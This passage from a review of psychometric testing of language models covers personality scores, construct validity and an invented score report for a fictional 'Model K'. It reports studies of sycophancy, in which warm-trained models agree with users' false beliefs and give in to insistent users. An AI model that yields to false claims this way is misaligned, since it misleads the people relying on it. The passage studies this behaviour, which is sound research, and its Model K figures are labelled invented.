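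The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 8.6 points higher on medical questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, presumably for the worse conditions.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so training on rewritten replies does not by itself explain the loss of accuracy. All but the smallest of the warm models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so the warm models had not become less capable overall. Using a system prompt to tell models to be warm had similar but weaker and less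 consistent effects.

The experiment included no questionnaires, so it can't show whether these models would have described themselves as warm or as more likely to agree with a mistaken user. It does show that training a model's manner can change how it treats facts. In Han and colleagues' experiments, an agreeable persona prompt hardly affected sycophancy, but those experiments used moral dilemmas with no correct answer, so the difference in results may come from the task as well as from the training.

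### What could reconcile the results

Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training a model on behaviour may strengthen the otherwise weak link between its self-reports and its behaviour. However, Wang and colleagues got accurate self-reports by adding one trained direction to a model without changing its weights. The link may therefore already exist, and how researchers find the direction may matter more than whether they steer or retrain the model. In other tasks, Wang and colleagues found that trained directions had little in common with those calculated by subtracting averages, the method used to find most of the nine risk directions.

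The variety of the examples could also matter. Wang and colleagues' training data covered many scenarios, and the common feature of the right answers was their riskiness. Each choice-based direction came from a single game, so a feature of that game could separate the examples just as well.

Model size explains less, because the models that accurately reported a preference for risk had 9 and 12 billion parameters, not many more than the 7 or 8 billion of those that did not. Weckauff and colleagues found a similar split between accurate and inaccurate self-descriptions in a much larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters.

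The difference is probably due in part to how direct the question is. "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" refers to what the model has learned, whereas an item about being talkative does not. Kocielnik and colleagues likewise found earlier that questions about a specific behaviour predicted it better than the Big Five did, at least within one conversation. But DOSPERT items are also directly about risk, and the choice-based directions hardly affected responses to them either.

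To separate these explanations, researchers could train steering directions on varied risky choices in the same four models, then give those models both games, both questionnaires and the direct questions about risk. If the direct answers changed but the DOSPERT scores did not, the apparent self-knowledge would probably be little more than a tendency to use words about risk. If the results of both questionnaires and both games shifted together, the earlier gap would probably have come from the method used to find the directions.

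## How scores should be interpreted

Even if researchers found an internal signal that changed a model's answers and actions together, it would not settle what an agreeableness score of 4.2 out of 5 describes. Researchers interpret such scores differently, and each interpretation requires different evidence. Some treat the score as a trait of the model, some think it comes from misusing a test made for people, and others think it describes whatever character the prompt evoked.

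### Scores as traits of the model

Serapio-García and colleagues hold that a personality score counts as a measurement once the test has proved reliable and valid for the model. This makes personality an empirical question of whether the scores relate to one another and to other measures as expected, and nobody has to settle whether a neural network can have a character. The base models in their study did not meet this standard.

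But their evidence comes from persona prompts, so it supports claims about role-playing more than claims about the model's default disposition. Ye and colleagues distinguish this disposition from a model's ability to simulate others, and suggest that the two may need different validation. They cite research in which a model used partly different internal components to express values by default and on instruction. Claims about the default disposition need evidence from models tested without personas, and in such tests Meyer and colleagues traced most of the differences between models to response bias.

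Ye and colleagues favour psychometrics for models, but they don't defend using human tests unchanged. They compare this to a familiar mistake in cross-cultural research, taking a questionnaire from one culture to another without checking that the concept means the same in both. They also point out that models have no norms. A person's raw score gets its meaning from a reference group, such as other students of the same age. Nobody has defined such a group for models, so it is unclear whether a score of 4.2 is high or ordinary.

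### Tests calibrated on people

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that a psychological test consists of both its questions and a statistical model fitted to a particular population. They compare giving such a test to a language model with strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, which may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. A language model's answers may relate to the trait being measured differently from people's. The trait may also be the wrong one to look for, since the Big Five summarise how people differ in thinking, feeling and behaving, and models may differ in other ways.

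Their example is the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things." In 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained 36 percent of the variance in the answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6 percent. They conclude that the item can't measure a model's personality.

This example is weaker than it looks, because a standardised loading also depends on how much the respondents differ. Suppose the item works in GPT-4 exactly as it does in people, and let s be the spread of openness among the runs, with people's spread set to 1. Then

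loading = 0.6s / √(0.36s² + 0.64)

The loading is 0.60 when s = 1 and 0.25 when s = 0.34. The runs differed only by chance, so their spread could easily have been that small. Sühr and colleagues' earlier experiments with personas are better evidence for their position.

Their argument about risky tests is more convincing. They follow the psychologist Paul Meehl, who thought that a theory earns support only from tests it could easily have failed. Comparing a model's average score with people's is not such a test. A model that gives the same answer to every item on a balanced scale scores at the midpoint, and human averages on the BFI-2 are near it, between 2.89 and 3.66. A match makes the model look human, and a researcher can explain a mismatch by saying that the model has a different personality.

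Sühr and colleagues want tests designed for AI, but they leave open whether the subject is a single model or a population of models, and what a representative sample would be when thousands of models are derived from a few. Writing new items won't be enough on its own, since Contreras's questionnaire about models' own habits also hardly predicted their behaviour. The objection to using human tests has less force when the tests have right answers. If a company needs a model that can follow who knows what in a story, the model's success rate on such stories is useful whether or not the test was calibrated on people. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models usefully, and object mainly to calling the result a measurement of intelligence or personality.

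### Scores as descriptions of a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as a system that continues a script. The prompt sketches a helpful assistant, and the model produces what such a character would probably say next. They argue that the model never commits to one character, and illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which the model claims to have thought of an object. If the player gives up and asks for the answer twice, the model may name two different objects, each consistent with its earlier answers. On this view, there is no authentic voice behind the characters.

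A personality score would then describe one of the characters that fit the conversation so far. But Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a newer view in which further training and the system prompt shape a fairly stable assistant persona that the model plays by default. An assigned role doesn't always replace that persona. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B answered one role-play prompt by saying it was both a large language model and an engineer. After the researchers steered its activations away from the assistant persona, it denied being a language model.

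Beckmann and Butlin ask which entity a mental state would belong to. Their candidates include the model, the model as it runs in one conversation, and the persona. The same question matters for test scores because a tester could learn nothing about the next conversation from a trait that belonged only to the current one, whereas a trait of the persona would last as long as the persona did.

The role-play view explains why persona prompts can outweigh a model's default and why answering a questionnaire changed what models did later in the same conversation. But if every inconsistency can count as a change of character, no result could contradict the view. To make it testable, researchers would have to say in advance which prompts should evoke the same character, then check whether the scores agree.

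Scores are still relevant if a model is only playing a character. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) discusses an agent that makes purchases for its user, and finds little difference between playing the assistant and being one, since the money is spent either way. The user needs to know whether the character that answered the questionnaire is also the one that does the work.

### Nomological networks

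Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of predicted relations between the construct, other constructs and things researchers can observe. A test is valid to the extent that its scores show those relations.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers nomological networks, which specify how attributes should relate to one another, the best foundation for testing models. The main rival is Denny Borsboom's account, in which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and causes the differences in scores. That is hard to establish for a model, because research on model internals has mostly explained narrow behaviours. Freiesleben recommends specifying the network first, then writing tests for specific tasks and checking whether scores correlate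 across models as predicted. For example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.

A nomological network for agreeableness in assistants might predict that two agreeableness questionnaires give similar results, that users find high-scoring assistants kind, and that these assistants reply more gently to criticism. It should also predict that agreeableness is unrelated to a preference for the option labelled "A".

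When a prediction fails, it is hard to tell why. If models that score high on agreeableness don't give in to users more often, the questionnaire or the task may be faulty, or the finding that agreeable people conform may not carry over to assistants. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, which seems sensible because researchers have checked few machine learning benchmarks thoroughly. Changing the network of expected relationships changes what "agreeable" means, and if a researcher changes it after every failed prediction, no result can count against it.

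Two ability scores can also correlate as predicted only because larger models do better on both. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) shows that standard factor analysis of benchmark results produces one dominant factor, which appears to be a proxy for model size. Kearns instead uses a statistical model in which size influences an LLM's capabilities, and those capabilities influence its scores, which also contain measurement error. This removed the dominant factor and predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than methods based on size-related trends. A correlation between emotional intelligence and theory of mind scores needs the same adjustment for size and measurement error before it can support a theory of how the two abilities are related.

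Freiesleben notes that it is easier to give many tests to the same models than to the same people. But there are too few models, so each correlation remains uncertain no matter how many tests they take.

### Validating a use of the score

In Michael Kane's argument-based view of validity, researchers validate a particular interpretation and use of a score, not the test itself. For example, a questionnaire could be good enough to check that a persona prompt changed how a chatbot describes itself, but useless for predicting whether the chatbot will mislead a customer.

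Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the idea as a formula:

M ∧ A → I

Measurements justify an inference only when combined with assumptions. The researcher states the inference and lists the assumptions, collects evidence for and against the assumptions, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

*AgentStripes* (2026), a proposed rating system for AI agents, divides Kane's argument into four steps. Suppose a company wants to put a model on its complaints desk because it scored 4.2 for agreeableness:

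| Step | What the company has to assume |
|---|---|
| Scoring | The answers reflect what the items say, and not a habit of agreeing |
| Generalisation | Other wordings, orders and items would give a similar score |
| Extrapolation | A model that describes itself as kind also treats angry customers kindly |
| Decision | Kinder replies make it the better choice, even allowing for cost and errors |

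*AgentStripes* offers evidence for only parts of the scoring and generalisation steps of its argument. Many personality studies of models offer no evidence beyond these two steps, although the company's decision depends mostly on extrapolation.

Findings from separate studies may not support a conclusion when combined, even if the evidence for each is good. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that studies often use the same word but measure different things. To measure "sycophancy", Han and colleagues counted how often a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma, while Ibrahim and colleagues counted errors after a user stated a false belief. If one study linked agreeableness to changed answers on dilemmas and another linked factual errors to harm, the two together would not show that agreeable models harm users. The problem extends beyond psychological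 tests, since Reynolds cites a review by Bean and colleagues that documented validity weaknesses across 445 language model benchmarks.

### The evidence that three common claims need

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Model A is more agreeable than model B | The same prompt, settings and items for both; balanced keying; a gap larger than the effect of rewording and reordering; items that work alike in both models; a matching difference in behaviour |
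| This model is more agreeable than people | All of that for the model and a defined group of people; scalar invariance between them; comparable instructions |
| This model will resist pressure from users | Direct trials in the setting where people will use it; several kinds of pressure over several turns; cases in which the user is right; a failure rate with its margin of error |

A claim that one model is more agreeable than another assumes that the test items work the same way for both, which is hard to show. Sühr and colleagues warn that two models may not be comparable on the same test because developers tune them on different data. Two models are too few for a factor analysis, but a tester can at least compare their scores item by item. A higher agreeableness score is more convincing if the model leads on all nine items than if the difference comes only from the item about being helpful,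 since developers train models to be helpful.

No questionnaire result so far supports the second claim. A researcher could test a narrower one by having people and the model reply to the same messages, then asking raters to judge how kind the replies are without knowing which ones the model wrote. If the model's replies were rated higher, the researcher could say that it wrote kinder replies to those messages than those people did.

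The third claim doesn't require a personality score. Agreeableness is at best an indirect sign of how a model handles pressure, and a tester can apply the pressure directly. The user must be right in some of the test conversations. Otherwise, a model that never changes its mind would get a perfect score. Even if a model never gives in during 100 independent conversations, its true failure rate could still be about 3 percent.

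### A worked score report

The following results are invented. They describe a fictional assistant called Model K.

| Construct | Test | Result | What it licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | Big Five Inventory, agreeableness | 4.2 out of 5; 3.8 to 4.5 across five wordings | K describes itself as kind under these prompts |
| Values | Privacy against security | Chose privacy in 70% of forced choices; took a side in 12% when free to decline | K leans towards privacy when it has to choose |
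| Emotional intelligence | Written scenarios with an answer key | 81%; reference group 60% | K matches the key more often than this group did |
| Theory of mind | Short stories with true-belief controls | 96% on beliefs; 62% on what the character does next | K tracks who knows what, but often fails to use it |
| Self-efficacy | Forecasts for 200 coding tasks | Predicted 75% success, achieved 50%; AUROC 0.64 | K is overconfident on these tasks and sorts them only a little better than chance |

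A habit of agreeing with statements can't account for K's agreeableness score, though a habit of giving answers that make it look good could. K averaged 4.6 on the forward items and 2.2 on the reversed ones before reversal, which gives an estimated trait of 4.2 and a bias toward agreeing of 0.4. The values result is weak evidence of how K behaves in ordinary conversations, where it would probably decline to take a side. The emotional intelligence score may show only that K picks popular answers. Subtracting 25 points from every self-efficacy forecast would correct the average, but it wouldn't help a user tell which tasks K will fail.

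The report also separately measures how K responds to pressure, which readers could not have worked out from its agreeableness score. In 300 conversations where the user insisted on something false, K gave in 33 times (11 percent, with a margin of error spanning roughly 8 to 15 percent). In another 300 where the user was right, K accepted the correction 270 times.

Averaging scores across the five constructs can mislead. Rescaled to run from 0 to 100, K's main scores are 80, 70, 81, 96 and 75, which average 80.4. If K learned to predict its success accurately, its stated confidence would fall from 75 to 50, lowering the average to 75.4 even though K's self-knowledge had improved. If the tester had counted choices of security instead of privacy, the 70 would become 30 and the average 72.4, with no change in K's behavior.

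Averaging makes sense for items that reflect one trait, because their errors tend to cancel out. Sühr and colleagues contrast this with a formative score, which is a weighted sum of its parts, so the weights define what it means. Their example is MMLU, which has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. A plain average counts law almost six times as heavily as chemistry, though nobody has argued that law is a better sign of intelligence. A total for Model K would need weights chosen for a particular use, and it is hard to think of a use for which more agreeableness could make up for worse theory of mind.

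### What a report should disclose

A reader can check these interpretations only if the report includes the following:

- **Model version and date.** Developers update models without changing their names, and a score may not apply to the next version.
- **The full prompt.** This includes the system prompt and any persona, since they may determine which character answers.
- **Runs and settings.** More runs reduce the uncertainty from sampling, but not from the wording, so the report should give the spread across runs and across wordings separately.
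- **Item order.** The order of the answer options matters too, as does whether the model could see its earlier answers.
- **Refusals.** The report should say how many there were and how the tester scored them. In their GPT-4 example, Sühr and colleagues counted refusals as neutral. If a model averages 4.5 on six items and refuses three, that rule lowers its score to 4.0.
- **The judge.** If a language model scored the answers, readers need its version and its prompt.
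- **A separate behavioural check.** It should take place in a new conversation, and the report should give its reliability.

The details of how an LLM judge scored responses are worth reporting even when its scores agree well with people's. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters scored transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but only at about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact information, apparently because both ChatGPT and the human raters mistook negative words for rejection.

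Changing the judge's prompt can even make it mark too many comments instead of too few. Pita compares studies in which GPT-4 looked for appeals to authority in online comments. GPT-4 found about 15 percent of the comments that people had marked when it answered a separate yes-or-no question for each moral concern, but it marked far too many when it saw all the concerns at once.
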